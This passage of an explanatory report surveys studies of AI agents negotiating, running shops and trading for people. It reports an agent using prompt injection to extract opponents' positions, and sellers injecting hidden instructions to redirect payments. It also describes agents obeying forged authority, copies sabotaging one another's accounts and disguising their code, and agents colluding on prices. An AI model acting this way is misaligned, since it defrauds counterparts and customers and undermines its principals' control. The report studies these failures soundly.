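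A language model rated each agent's instructions for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (firmness in pressing its own interests). An agent could score high on both.

| Outcome | Warmer agents | More dominant agents |
|---|---|---|
| Value kept in price negotiations, including failures | More | More |
| Points earned in contract negotiations, including failures | More | No clear effect |
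| Points earned in contract negotiations that ended in a deal | Fewer | More |
| The other side's satisfaction | Higher | No clear effect |

Warm agents did well because they reached more deals, but in contract negotiations that ended in a deal, they got less. Suppose a warm agent reaches a deal in 90 per cent of negotiations and keeps 45 per cent of the surplus in each deal, while a tougher one reaches a deal in 70 per cent and keeps 55 per cent. Across all negotiations, the warm agent averages 40.5 per cent of the surplus and the tougher one 38.5 per cent. A principal with another offer to fall back on loses less when talks fail, and so might prefer the tougher agent.

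These are correlations, since nobody assigned warmth to agents at random. People who wrote friendly instructions may also have written better ones. Warmth in this study also mostly meant tone. Warm agents asked more questions and gave thanks more often, and an agent can do both while refusing to concede on price.

One of the best agents at claiming value hid instructions in its messages, a technique known as prompt injection, which led opposing models to reveal their bargaining positions. Whenever an opponent later offered worse terms than it had revealed, the agent asked how it was supposed to accept them. Firmness alone would not protect a delegate from this, because the attack works when the delegate treats an opponent's message as an instruction.

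The same agent ranked in the bottom 12 per cent for the other side's satisfaction, which hurt it in the competition because satisfaction counted towards the final ranking. An attacker in a one-off sale between strangers would have little reason to care about the other side's satisfaction. But the agent that earned the most points in contract negotiations prepared at length, kept its reasoning hidden, and still had the second-highest satisfaction score.

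### The cost of conceding quickly

In December 2026, Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) reported on a Yale study of which of five leading models bargains best, but did not name the models. The description matches *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, an April paper by Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), a mostly Yale team. The models in that paper all date from 2025, so the results describe an older generation.

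Every model bought from and sold to every other model and itself, over the same 600 products. A profitable deal was possible for 400 of them. The instructions already advised the agents to open aggressively and to concede in shrinking steps. These are the results for the 400 products:

| Model | Surplus share as buyer | Deals as buyer | Surplus share as seller | Deals as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
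| o3 | 47% | 98% | 77% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 97% | 73% | 92% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 35% | 94% | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 94% | 58% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 86% | 58% | 95% |

Sellers did better overall, probably because they posted the first price. OpenAI's o3 got the best terms in both roles and closed the most deals, so bargaining hard does not have to mean closing fewer deals.

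As a seller, o3 conceded faster than any other model, giving up 55 per cent of its remaining margin per round. Whether a concession is soft depends on where the agent started, and o3 opened at about three times its cost, while the others opened at about twice theirs. With a cost of $100, o3 would ask for $304 and then come down to about $192. A seller with the same cost that opened at $214 and gave up only 43 per cent of its margin would come down to $165.

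Gemini 2.5 Flash was the weakest buyer. In successful negotiations, it gave up 67 per cent of its remaining bargaining room per round, compared with 47 per cent for o3. Bergemann and colleagues conclude that accommodating buyers get worse prices and fewer deals. Their conclusion about prices is convincing, but the one about fewer deals is less so, because they measured concessions only in successful negotiations, which cannot show why the others failed.

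The other 200 products offered no profitable deal, because the seller's minimum was above the buyer's maximum. With o3 as the buyer, GPT-4.1 still sold below its own minimum in 11.5 per cent of cases, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 9.5 per cent. Averaged over all five buyers, their rates were 2.3 and 1.9 per cent, exactly a fifth as high, which means that neither model made this mistake with any buyer other than o3. A firm that tested either seller against only the other four buyers would have concluded that it never sold below its minimum.

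A large difference in surplus share can amount to a small difference in money. In simulated retail negotiations described in Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, buyers with weaker agents paid only about 2 per cent more than they would have in an even match. It can cost buyers much more when an agent exceeds their limit. The same source describes a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone and whose agent agreed to $900.

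Patience can also shrink the surplus, an effect the Yale experiment left out because a deal in the tenth round was worth as much as one in the first. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) studied supply contracts that lose value with delay. The agents agreed 98 to 99 per cent of the time and secured about 95 per cent of the surplus before losses from delay. But they took three rounds on average, and those losses left only about 66 per cent. Ideal players would have settled in one or two rounds and kept at least 93 per cent.

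Comparisons with people and simpler programs suggest that language models tend to be cautious. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), 216 people and several leading models earned about the same in their own groups. Programs built on probability calculations earned more by making aggressive proposals, even though other players often rejected those proposals.

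### Early concessions and even splits

Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, describe two habits that could explain this caution. Agents concede too early, and they anchor on fairness, which draws them towards an even split when a better trade is available. The paper suggests that training for agreeableness may cause both habits, but Albayaydh and Zhao did not test this.

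The evidence for these observations is thin. The study ran 30 trials per condition on two models and mainly reports agreement rates. The models reached a deal in about 97 and 93 per cent of trials in free conversation, and in every trial under a fixed procedure of offers and replies. A high agreement rate is compatible with soft bargaining, but it doesn't measure who got the better terms.

A more informative companion experiment used a sealed-bid auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. A bidder does best by bidding exactly what the item is worth to it, because its bid affects only whether it wins, not what it pays. One model bid exactly that amount in all 30 trials, while the other did so once, although its bids were usually close.

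A bidder in that auction loses nothing by revealing its true limit, but the cologne buyer revealed its limit while haggling and lost the whole surplus. A model that is equally open in both settings would look rational in the auction and easy to exploit when haggling.

### Agents that ask for too much

Newer models can have the opposite problem. In Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, had instructions to maximise their own gains. In most tests, all the agents in a game were copies of the same model. One of the games was a double auction with three buyers and three sellers:

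1. Each buyer submits one bid and each seller one asking price, at the same time, and nobody can revise them.
2. The auction pairs the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the second-highest with the second-lowest, and so on.
3. A pair trades halfway between its two prices if the bid is at least as high as the asking price. At the first pair that fails this test, trading stops.

Suppose a buyer values an item at $80 and it costs the seller $40. If the buyer bids $65 and the seller asks for $55, they trade at $60 and gain $20 each. If each tries to take most of the $40 surplus, the buyer might bid $45 and the seller might ask for $75, so they don't trade and neither gains anything.

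Erdogan and colleagues compared auctions in which agents knew only how the buyers' values and the sellers' costs ranked with auctions in which they knew everyone's exact figures. The table shows how much of the available surplus the agents realised:

| Model | Rankings only | Exact figures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
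| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

The exact figures led sellers in all ten models to ask for more above their costs, and buyers in nine of the ten to bid further below their values. Opus and Grok still submitted prices that would have paired the right buyers with the right sellers and captured more than 99 per cent of the surplus, but the trades failed because the bids were below the asking prices. The damage was worst where even the least profitable worthwhile trade had a large surplus, which gave both sides more to bargain over.

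Opus lost the surplus because the trades never happened, so no counterpart gained it. The problem also occurred between different models. When Erdogan and colleagues paired four of the models with one another, all six combinations did worse with exact figures, by 4.9 to 14.6 points.

In a barter game, by contrast, hard bargaining took value from the other side. Two agents exchanged goods that they valued differently, and in some markets the second agent had more room to gain at the first one's expense. When GPT-6 Sol agents learned each other's exact values instead of just how the other ranked the goods, the second agent's gain rose by 11.1 per cent of the maximum surplus and the first agent's fell by 22.5 per cent. So even a current model can lose heavily to a copy of itself. But when Claude Sonnet 5 agents learned the exact values, both gained.

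### Why the same model can be soft and grasping

Opus 5.5 was greedy only in some settings. When two copies haggled over a single item and knew each other's limits, they reached much more even agreements with six messages than with two. Erdogan and colleagues scored agreements on a scale from 0 for a completely one-sided split to 1 for an even one. Opus averaged 0.92 with six messages, about the score for a 64–36 split, and 0.24 with two, about the score for a 94–6 split.

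A negotiation limited to two messages is an ultimatum game, with one offer and one reply. With full information, GPT-5.1 sellers took 97.3 per cent of the surplus when they made the offer and 0.4 per cent when they answered one. Both results fit a player that cares only about its own score, because such a player offers almost nothing and accepts anything above zero. Someone who saw the model in only one of these roles would call it either ruthless or a pushover, depending on the role.

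A longer conversation gives the weaker side a chance to object. In one barter negotiation, GPT-5.1 called its counteroffer "more balanced" although it raised its own share from 26.7 to 93.3 per cent. The other agent challenged this, and they settled on a more even split. A sealed-bid auction gives agents no chance to object, which may be why Opus did so badly there despite sharing well in six-message talks.

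More messages don't help every model, though. Grok 4.7 sellers still got 98.7 per cent of the surplus when they opened a six-message negotiation, but 17.4 per cent when the buyer opened. The side that opens has the last chance to make an offer, in the fifth message, because the sixth can only accept or reject. With full information, GPT-5.1 made a last offer in 57 per cent of its negotiations, and three-quarters of those offers demanded more than it had before. An agent that expects talks to become fairer as they go on could be unprepared for these higher demands.

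What a model knows about the other side also affects how well it bargains. The cologne buyer couldn't see the seller's cost, so it couldn't tell whether a refusal was a bluff. A model that knows the other side's limit can aim for it. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept offers worse than no deal in 8.9 per cent of bargaining sessions when it knew only its own limit, and never when it knew both limits. These were mistakes rather than generosity, because its own limit was enough to rule the offers out.

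The contrast is clearest in Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was the weakest buyer in the Yale experiment but defected almost every time in Payne and Alloui-Cros's shortest matches. The prompt in those matches listed the payoff for every combination of moves. When negotiating a price, the model had to work out for itself how far the seller would lower it.

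## Shops and markets run by agents

In the negotiation experiments, researchers wrote the counterpart's instructions or trained it, but customers in a shop choose their own methods and tell one another what works. Since 2025, AI companies have let agents run small shops and trade people's belongings, mostly among the companies' own employees. The agents running shops lost money to customers who pressured or tricked them. When agents traded with each other on people's behalf, the deals were mostly sensible, but people represented by a weaker model got worse prices.

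### An office shop

In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop was a small fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Staff from Anthropic's partner Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, restocked the shelves and acted as the wholesaler without telling the model. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, a workplace chat program. It was told to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

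The customers, all Anthropic employees, talked Claudius into issuing many discount codes. Many others then used those discounts to get their own quoted prices reduced. Claudius also gave some goods away, from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. One employee's light-hearted request for a cube had started a craze. Claudius quoted prices for the cubes without doing any research, and it took its steepest loss when it bought a large batch to sell for less than it had paid.

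Claudius also offered Anthropic employees 25 per cent off. When one of them pointed out that 99 per cent of its customers were employees, Claudius called this an excellent point and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. Because nearly every customer qualified, the discount was in effect a price cut. On an item that cost the shop $2.40 and sold for $3.00, it would turn a 60-cent profit into a 15-cent loss.

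Anthropic speculated that Claude's training as a helpful assistant had made it "far too willing to immediately accede to user requests". This explanation fits the discounts and free goods, but not the other mistakes. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. An agent eager to please would have ordered the drink, and the shop would have made $85. Claudius also charged $3.00 for Coke Zero next to a fridge where employees could take it for free, and for a while it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist.

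Claudius refused when the employees who got discounts also tried to order sensitive items and get instructions for making harmful substances. Its training had presumably covered such requests much more thoroughly than haggling over snacks.

Anthropic put many of the failures down to inadequate tools and prompts, which it thought would be fairly easy to fix.

### New tools and a manager

A second report on Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in December 2025, describes the company's attempt to improve the shop. The company replaced the original model with Claude Sonnet 4 and later with Sonnet 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for every item in stock, look up prices with a web browser, and collect payment before placing an order. Its new instructions also required it to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Loss-making weeks became rare, and the business opened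 branches in New York and London.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash that had to approve its financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and giveaways by half. But Cash was not much stricter than Claudius. It refused more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and refunding a $10 item loses as much revenue as discounting four such items by 25 per cent. Cash and Claudius ran on the same model, and Anthropic concluded that they shared many blind spots. It thought the compulsory checks had helped much more than the manager.

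It is unclear from this how much the newer models contributed, because the tools, prompts and procedures also changed. Anthropic notes that Claudius's employee customers had also begun to tire of pressing it for deals, which would have reduced discounts even if the agent had stayed the same.

Employees still succeeded when they tried something other than asking for a discount. One proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Cash called the idea brilliant and drew up terms for 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound. The shop would pay the customer the difference if the market price was higher, and the customer would pay the shop if it was lower. Cash had taken the 65 cents from the middle of a supplier's range of 50 to 80 cents, so the shop stood to gain or lose up to $60, with no payment for taking the risk. Cash dropped the plan only when another employee mentioned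 that a 1958 law bans such contracts in the United States.

In another case, an employee claimed that their whole part of the organisation had voted to name the manager "Big Dawg", then suggested changing this to "Big Mihir" after the colleague who had proposed it. Claudius accepted the vote without evidence and announced that Mihir, a human, was now the company's chief executive. The people running the project had to intervene.

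Anthropic traces many of these problems to training for helpfulness, and compares the agents to a friend who just wants to be nice. The comparison fits the refunds better than the onion deal or the election. In the onion deal, the agents failed to ask what the shop would gain, and in the election, Claudius believed a claim it could have checked by asking other employees.

### The Wall Street Journal's newsroom

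After its own staff lost interest in tricking Claudius, Anthropic installed the shop at *The Wall Street Journal*, where reporters could test the setups from both phases. Nearly 70 journalists joined the Slack channel, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

In the newspaper's own account, which To Vima republished, one reporter spent hours and sent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius to embrace its communist roots. Claudius then announced an "Ultra-Capitalist Free-for-All", which was supposed to last a day. Next, the newspaper's director of data journalism told Claudius that it was breaking a company rule, which he had made up, about revealing someone's identity in the chat, and that it must stop charging for goods. Claudius set every price to zero.

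Seymour Cash did not stop this. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI kiosk agent bought a PlayStation 5, ordered a live fish* reports that staff forged notes of a board meeting that suspended Cash's authority, and both agents accepted them without question. Prices fell to zero again. Claudius also approved buying a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes", several bottles of wine and a live fish, and the shop gave them all away. The shop lost more than $1,000 within three weeks, although the newspaper later returned the PlayStation.

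The journalists had two advantages that an ordinary customer could also have. They could keep trying, because they lost only time when an attempt failed, and Claudius kept answering long after most shopkeepers would have ended the conversation. They also needed only one success between them, because the shop charged everyone the same prices. An agent can therefore turn down nearly every trick and still lose its stock. If each attempt independently has a 1 per cent chance of working and 70 people make one attempt each, the chance that at least one of them gets free goods for everybody is about 50 per cent. With two attempts each, it is about 75 per cent.

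The forged notes did not depend on Claudius being generous, because a ruthless shopkeeper that could not tell a real board resolution from a fake one would also obey it and give away the same goods. The 140-message conversation is closer to what people usually mean by softness, but the cause is still uncertain. The Decoder mentions the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once, as a possible reason Claudius failed to follow its own rules.

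Neither shop shows how much an agent would lose in normal trade. The testers were enjoying themselves, and Anthropic had invited them to find weaknesses. The published stories mostly describe tricks that worked, so there is no way to calculate a success rate. No one ran the same shop with a human clerk, or with a model that had not been trained to be helpful. Most customers would put in less effort than the journalists did, but a professional fraudster might put in more and would keep the goods.

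### Sixty-nine people and their agents

An agent running a shop faces people who can study it and pass on what they learn. In a market where agents represent both sides, each agent may face a counterpart as accommodating as itself. Anthropic ran such a market in December 2025 and published the results in *Project Deal* (2026).

It recruited 69 employees and gave each a $100 budget. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agents should negotiate. The agents then posted advertisements on Slack and haggled in ordinary language. They could not consult the employees, who could not step in.

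Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once, with the same people and the same goods. In two of them, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most advanced model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. One of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the participants then exchanged the goods in person. The four markets produced 782 deals in total.

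The next table compares the effect of having the stronger model with the effect of telling an agent to bargain aggressively:

| Outcome | Opus instead of Haiku | Aggressive instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an item sells | 6.6 points higher (borderline) | 5.2 points higher (not significant) |
| Price received as seller | $2.68 more | About $1 more, after allowing for asking prices (not significant) |
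| Price paid as buyer | $2.45 less | $0.56 more (not significant) |

People represented by Opus also completed about two more deals each. The average price was $20.05, so having Haiku as an agent instead of Opus cost buyers and sellers 12 or 13 per cent of a typical item's price. These estimates compare sales of the same item in different markets, so the difference can't be due to people with Opus owning better things. However, they cover only completed deals, and Anthropic acknowledges that they could overstate the effect if Opus was better at finding good opportunities.

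Sometimes the gap was much wider. An Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and competing buyers pushed the price up to $65. When Haiku represented the same seller, it asked $40 and a buyer talked it down to $35. A broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

Opus agents sold to Haiku agents at an average price of $24.18, compared with $18.63 when they sold to other Opus agents. The $5.55 difference is more than twice the $2.45 effect of a weaker buyer estimated from the same-item comparison. Some of the difference may be due to different items being sold in the two kinds of deal.

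### Why people did not notice

After the trading, Anthropic showed the participants what they would have bought and sold in each of the four markets and asked them to rank the results. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 preferred the Haiku result, a split that could easily arise by chance. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06.

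With only 28 people, the survey could have missed a moderate preference for Opus. It is also not surprising that nobody complained, since a seller who gets $38 for a broken bicycle has no reason to feel cheated without knowing that another agent got $65. The participants could see all four outcomes side by side, but the items traded differed as well as the prices, and most people would care more about getting the right item than about saving $2.45. In a real market they would see only one outcome. A principal therefore can't rely on satisfaction to judge whether a delegate is losing money.

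### Ability or kindness

Project Deal suggests that the people Haiku represented lost money because it was less capable than Opus, not because it was kinder. Each person's instructions, including any request for a friendly agent, stayed the same in all four markets, and only the model changed. If Haiku's main fault had been eagerness to please, it would probably have made more deals than Opus on worse terms, but it made fewer deals and still got worse terms. The Yale experiment found a similar pattern, with o3 closing the most deals at the best prices.

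The ruby sale also suggests that ability mattered. Haiku conceded only $5 to the buyer. Most of the $30 difference came from its lower asking price and the lack of rival bidders to push the price up. Even a very friendly seller could be skilled at setting a price and attracting several buyers.

However, Anthropic did not measure how readily each model conceded, so Haiku may have been both less skilled and more accommodating. The experiment also could not show how either model would cope with a counterpart that set out to exploit it. Anthropic says it did not make the market especially competitive, and the participants were colleagues. One told Claude that it was important to be seen as nice and not as a haggler.

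The bicycle sale shows how forgiving this market was. The buyer's agent, which ran on Opus, advertised that it had up to $100 to spend. The seller's agent asked for $75, the buyer offered $55, and they split the difference at $65. Revealing its budget had cost the cologne buyer its entire surplus, but the bicycle seller did not take advantage of the same mistake. A seller trained only to get the highest price would have asked for close to $100. Good results among friendly agents may therefore hide weaknesses that would lose money against less friendly ones.

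### Instructions to bargain hard

Participants who wanted a tough negotiator gained little from it. Aggressive sellers received about $6 more per item, but they had also given their agents asking prices about $26 higher. After Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices, the remaining advantage was small enough to be due to chance. If anything, aggressive buyers paid slightly more than other buyers.

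Anthropic concludes that the model mattered much more than the instructions, but its evidence about the model is stronger than its evidence about the instructions. Anthropic assigned the models at random, whereas people chose their own instructions, which Claude classified as aggressive or not by reading the interviews. The estimates are also imprecise. The figures for aggressive buyers imply a margin of error of about $4 either way, so aggressive instructions could have saved a buyer as much as Opus did without the experiment detecting it.

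In the repeated games of Pal and colleagues, cooperative models defected when the added sentence changed their goal to maximising their own points. An instruction such as "negotiate hard and lowball at first" changes the agent's manner but gives it no information about what the other side would accept. The agents could follow instructions about manner. One participant asked for an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and his agent stayed in character throughout, including while selling a toy dog.

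### Trading books

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) repeated the comparison under tighter control. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and told Claude in a short chat what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched the books and arranged swaps on an open trading floor. The aim was for everyone to go home with a book they would enjoy. Participants had also ranked ten of the books themselves, so the researchers could compare each result with what that person wanted.

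After a five-minute chat, agents correctly predicted which of two books their principal would prefer in 61 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but the agents were still wrong about nearly two pairs in five.

According to Anthropic, the market fell short of the best possible result mostly because the agents lacked information about their principals, and less because of how they traded. An agent that swapped away the book its principal would have liked best may have believed the other book was better, even if the trade might look too generous to an outsider. In Project Deal, an agent even bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

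Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. This removes one weakness of Project Deal, where participants chose their own instructions and the market ran only four times. An agent's model again affected how well it negotiated more than its instructions did. The result covers swaps between colleagues' agents, all versions of Claude, and should not be extended to a market with fraudsters.

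### Sellers that manipulate

Microsoft built *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market that included dishonest sellers. Customers' agents search for businesses, ask for offers and pay, while other agents represent the businesses. Microsoft says one set of experiments had 100 customer agents and 300 business agents in a restaurant market.

Some sellers used ordinary sales pressure. DIGIT lists false claims of a mention in the Michelin Guide, invitations to join 50,000 satisfied customers, and warnings about food poisoning. Other sellers used prompt injection, with hidden instructions meant to redirect the customer's payment. One of the best agents in the MIT competition used the same technique to make its opponents reveal their positions.

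Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most, but strong prompt injection affected some of its payments. Under the same attack, GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, sent all their payments to the manipulative seller, InfoQ (2025) reports. The two small models also paid dishonest sellers more in response to appeals to authority and claims of popularity.

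The models' reputations for niceness don't match how easily sellers manipulated them. Sonnet 4 was the only model that no seller could manipulate, even though it offered cooperation again after every round of mutual defection in the experiment by Pal and colleagues.

Sonnet 4 also ran Claudius's shop for part of phase two, when employees were still finding new ways to trick the shopkeeper. The two results are compatible because the conditions differed. Microsoft's sellers used a fixed set of tactics, while Anthropic's employees could watch how Claudius reacted and try something else. A model that resists known tricks may still fall for a new one. Claudius was also selling instead of buying, and it had to take instructions from several people whose authority it could not easily check.

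Honest sellers could also profit by replying quickly. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) found that every model tested strongly favoured the first offer it received. Replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as making a better offer. This bias can cost a principal money even when no seller lies or applies pressure, and it has little to do with generosity. A customer agent that waited for several offers before comparing them would be harder to exploit in this way.

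The best models came close to the ideal outcome for customers, but only when the search system found the right businesses. Their results got much worse as the market grew. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since released stronger ones.

More recent evidence suggests that newer models are better at spotting a liar. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody told the agent that a scout might be unreliable. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a false one would eventually contradict an honest one. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of Anthropic's Mythos 5 stayed near 85 per cent, while its Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62 per cent.

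This tests reasoning more than character, and the stronger models did better at it. But the liar was simple, and a more careful dishonest supplier could tell the truth about small matters until an important one came up. A buyer's agent in a private negotiation may also have no second source to check against. Anthropic says that agents still have few defences against people or programs trying to exploit them. Agents also lack the protection that human traders get from courts and each other's reputations.

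### Agents that act ruthlessly

Agents that give in to a friendly customer can be aggressive towards one another. Anthropic asked three copies of the same model to translate a piece of software, each into a different programming language. At first, no copy knew that the others existed. The copies of every model tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They shut down one another's programs, disabled one another's accounts and disguised their own code as somebody else's.

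How these conflicts ended depended on the model. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 per cent of its runs, sometimes after one copy had locked the others out. Most of the conflicts between copies of Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 ended by force or never ended. Affonso found that these two older models usually cooperated in games with clear payoffs, so cooperating in such games did not guarantee restraint when the agents' tasks conflicted.

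Agents have also behaved ruthlessly in simulated businesses. Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench Arena, in which several models operate competing vending machines and try to finish with the most money. In a run it described in early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded its rivals to fix prices and sold stock at a steep markup to one that was running short. Claudius behaved very differently, but it was an older agent and worked in a different setting, where it spent its days chatting with customers who wanted favours rather than competing against other businesses.

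Price-fixing also complicates the idea of a cooperative agent. In another Anthropic experiment, three to eight seller agents bought the same product at a wholesale price of 10, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. In a market like this, undercutting is equivalent to defecting. Suppose two sellers charge 15 and share 100 customers equally, for a profit of 250 each. If one cuts its price to 14.90 and attracts all the customers, it makes 490 and the other makes nothing. Repeated undercutting drives the price down towards 10, which is good for customers.

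The agents avoided this almost from the start. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they watched the public price list and matched each other's prices to the penny. They cooperated well with each other, and their customers paid more as a result.

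## Whether alignment training makes models exploitable

Anthropic suspected that helpfulness training had made Claudius too eager to please its customers. More generally, preference training may teach a model to give in to whoever it is talking to, including an opponent who wants its principal's money. Finished models go through several kinds of training, so testing this requires comparing versions of a model that were trained differently.

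### From raters to concessions

The argument has five steps:

1. People who rate answers tend to favour those that agree with them.
2. A model trained on such ratings becomes sycophantic, meaning that it adopts a user's opinion even when it knows better.
3. The habit carries over from users to other agents, including opponents.
4. An agent with this habit gives up money or points as readily as it gives up opinions.
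5. A selfish counterpart discovers this and profits from it.

The first two steps have the most support. Albayaydh and Zhao suggest that sycophancy may cause early concessions, citing a 2023 study by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues. That study found sycophancy in assistants trained on human preferences, across several model families, and traced part of it to the raters' preference for agreement.

Models vary a great deal in how easily they give way. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) tested three small chat models on questions they could reliably answer. When the user pushed back without giving an argument, Llama 3.1 8B abandoned the right answer 38.6 per cent of the time, Mistral 7B 10.7 per cent and Gemma 2 9B 0.8 per cent. A seller who says only "that's too low" applies much the same pressure. Reasoning seems to help only a little. In *Agentic Scaffolding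 Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), reasoning models gave in 17.3 per cent of the time and other models 21.5 per cent.

For the third step, *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) studies sycophancy in debates between agents, where a debater may drop a correct answer to match the others' wrong one. The experimenters make agents more or less sycophantic by changing their personas. The same method could test the fourth step by comparing the prices paid by buyers that differ only in how sycophantic they are, though it would not show where the sycophancy comes from. To test the whole chain, researchers would have to train copies of one model on ratings that favour agreement to different degrees, then train an opponent to exploit each copy. Nobody appears to have published either experiment.

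### Before and after preference training

Some developers release checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model, from several stages of its training. A base model has only learned to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it to imitate example answers, usually followed by preference training or reinforcement learning on some other reward. *M-CARE* (2026) argues that models' tendency to cooperate does not come purely from preference training, and calls for comparing the same model before and after that training.

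*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison for seven families of small open models. Copies of each checkpoint played one another for 200 rounds and could see the last 40. The table shows how often they cooperated, averaged over the seven families and four payoff settings. The last column shows how much the final training stage changed cooperation in a separate one-off decision.

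| Game | Base | After fine-tuning | After the final stage | Final stage's effect on a one-off decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute to a shared pool | 58% | 38% | 37% | +8.6 points |
| Take less from a shared resource | 65% | 31% | 23% | +3.5 |
| Pay to benefit two other players | 54% | 14% | 10% | −1.7 |
| Bear a cost that benefits everyone | 76% | 47% | 40% | +2.7 |
| Join a project that needs enough members | 87% | 76% | 78% | +1.9 |

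The evidence that preference training makes models generous is mixed. Cooperation rose slightly in the final training stage in most of the one-off decisions, but in repeated play it stayed about level or fell. Results also varied widely between model families, and one family, DeepSeekMath, finished with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems rather than preference training.

The base models' high cooperation may reflect near-random choice rather than kindness. In the game where players pay to benefit two others, base models paid about 54 per cent of the time, whether the benefit was 2.4 times the cost or only 1.1 times. Choosing by coin toss would give 50 per cent. Later training may have taught the models to consider the payoffs, which would lower their cooperation without making them less kind.

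Trained models also cooperated less when they could see more past rounds. Across six games, showing 40 rounds instead of two lowered cooperation by about 1 point in base models, 8 points after fine-tuning and 11 points after the final training stage. Perhaps the trained models kept retaliating for old defections, which would be the opposite of excessive forgiveness. But every player in a game was a copy of the same checkpoint, so the experiment can't show how the models would fare against an exploiter. The players also couldn't talk, so it can't show the effect of sycophancy, which is a response to what somebody says.

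*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) tested how well 120 pairs of base and aligned models predicted people's choices in games with conversation, including bargaining, persuasion and price negotiation. Each model read the record of a game up to the point where a person had to decide, rather than playing the game itself. The researchers recorded the probability the model gave to each possible choice, then calculated how well these probabilities correlated with 10,050 real decisions. The base model's predictions correlated better in 213 comparisons and the aligned model's in 22.

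This correlation measures how well a model fits human play, not how much it would earn. It also doesn't show whether aligned models are too soft, because a correlation ignores the overall level of the predictions. Suppose people accept three kinds of offer 20, 40 and 60 per cent of the time, and a model predicts 40, 60 and 80. The correlation is perfect, although the model is far too willing to accept.

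In the first round of bargaining, the aligned model did better than the base model in 61 comparisons and worse in 32, but from the second round on, the base model led 82 to 4. Shapira and colleagues argue that alignment teaches models how people think they should behave, but weakens their grasp of bluffing, retaliation and other behaviour that raters wouldn't endorse. An agent trained this way might fail to anticipate exploitation, out of naivety rather than generosity.

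### Chat models and reasoning models

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared ordinary chat models with reasoning models. In their prisoner's dilemma, two players had 100 points each and could keep them or give them all to the other, who received double. In their public goods game, four players could each put 100 points into a pool, which was doubled and divided equally, so a contributor got back only 50 of its own 100. These are the numbers of cooperative choices in 100 trials:

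| Chat model / reasoning model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 95 / 16 | 96 / 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 96 / 3 | 100 / 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 3 / 0 | 23 / 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 100 / 96 | 99 / 93 |

The reasoning model cooperated less in every pair, but the size of the drop varied widely. DeepSeek-V3 was selfish even without extra reasoning, while Claude stayed cooperative when it reasoned. The prompts also set no goal, so a model that gave its points away wasn't failing at its task.

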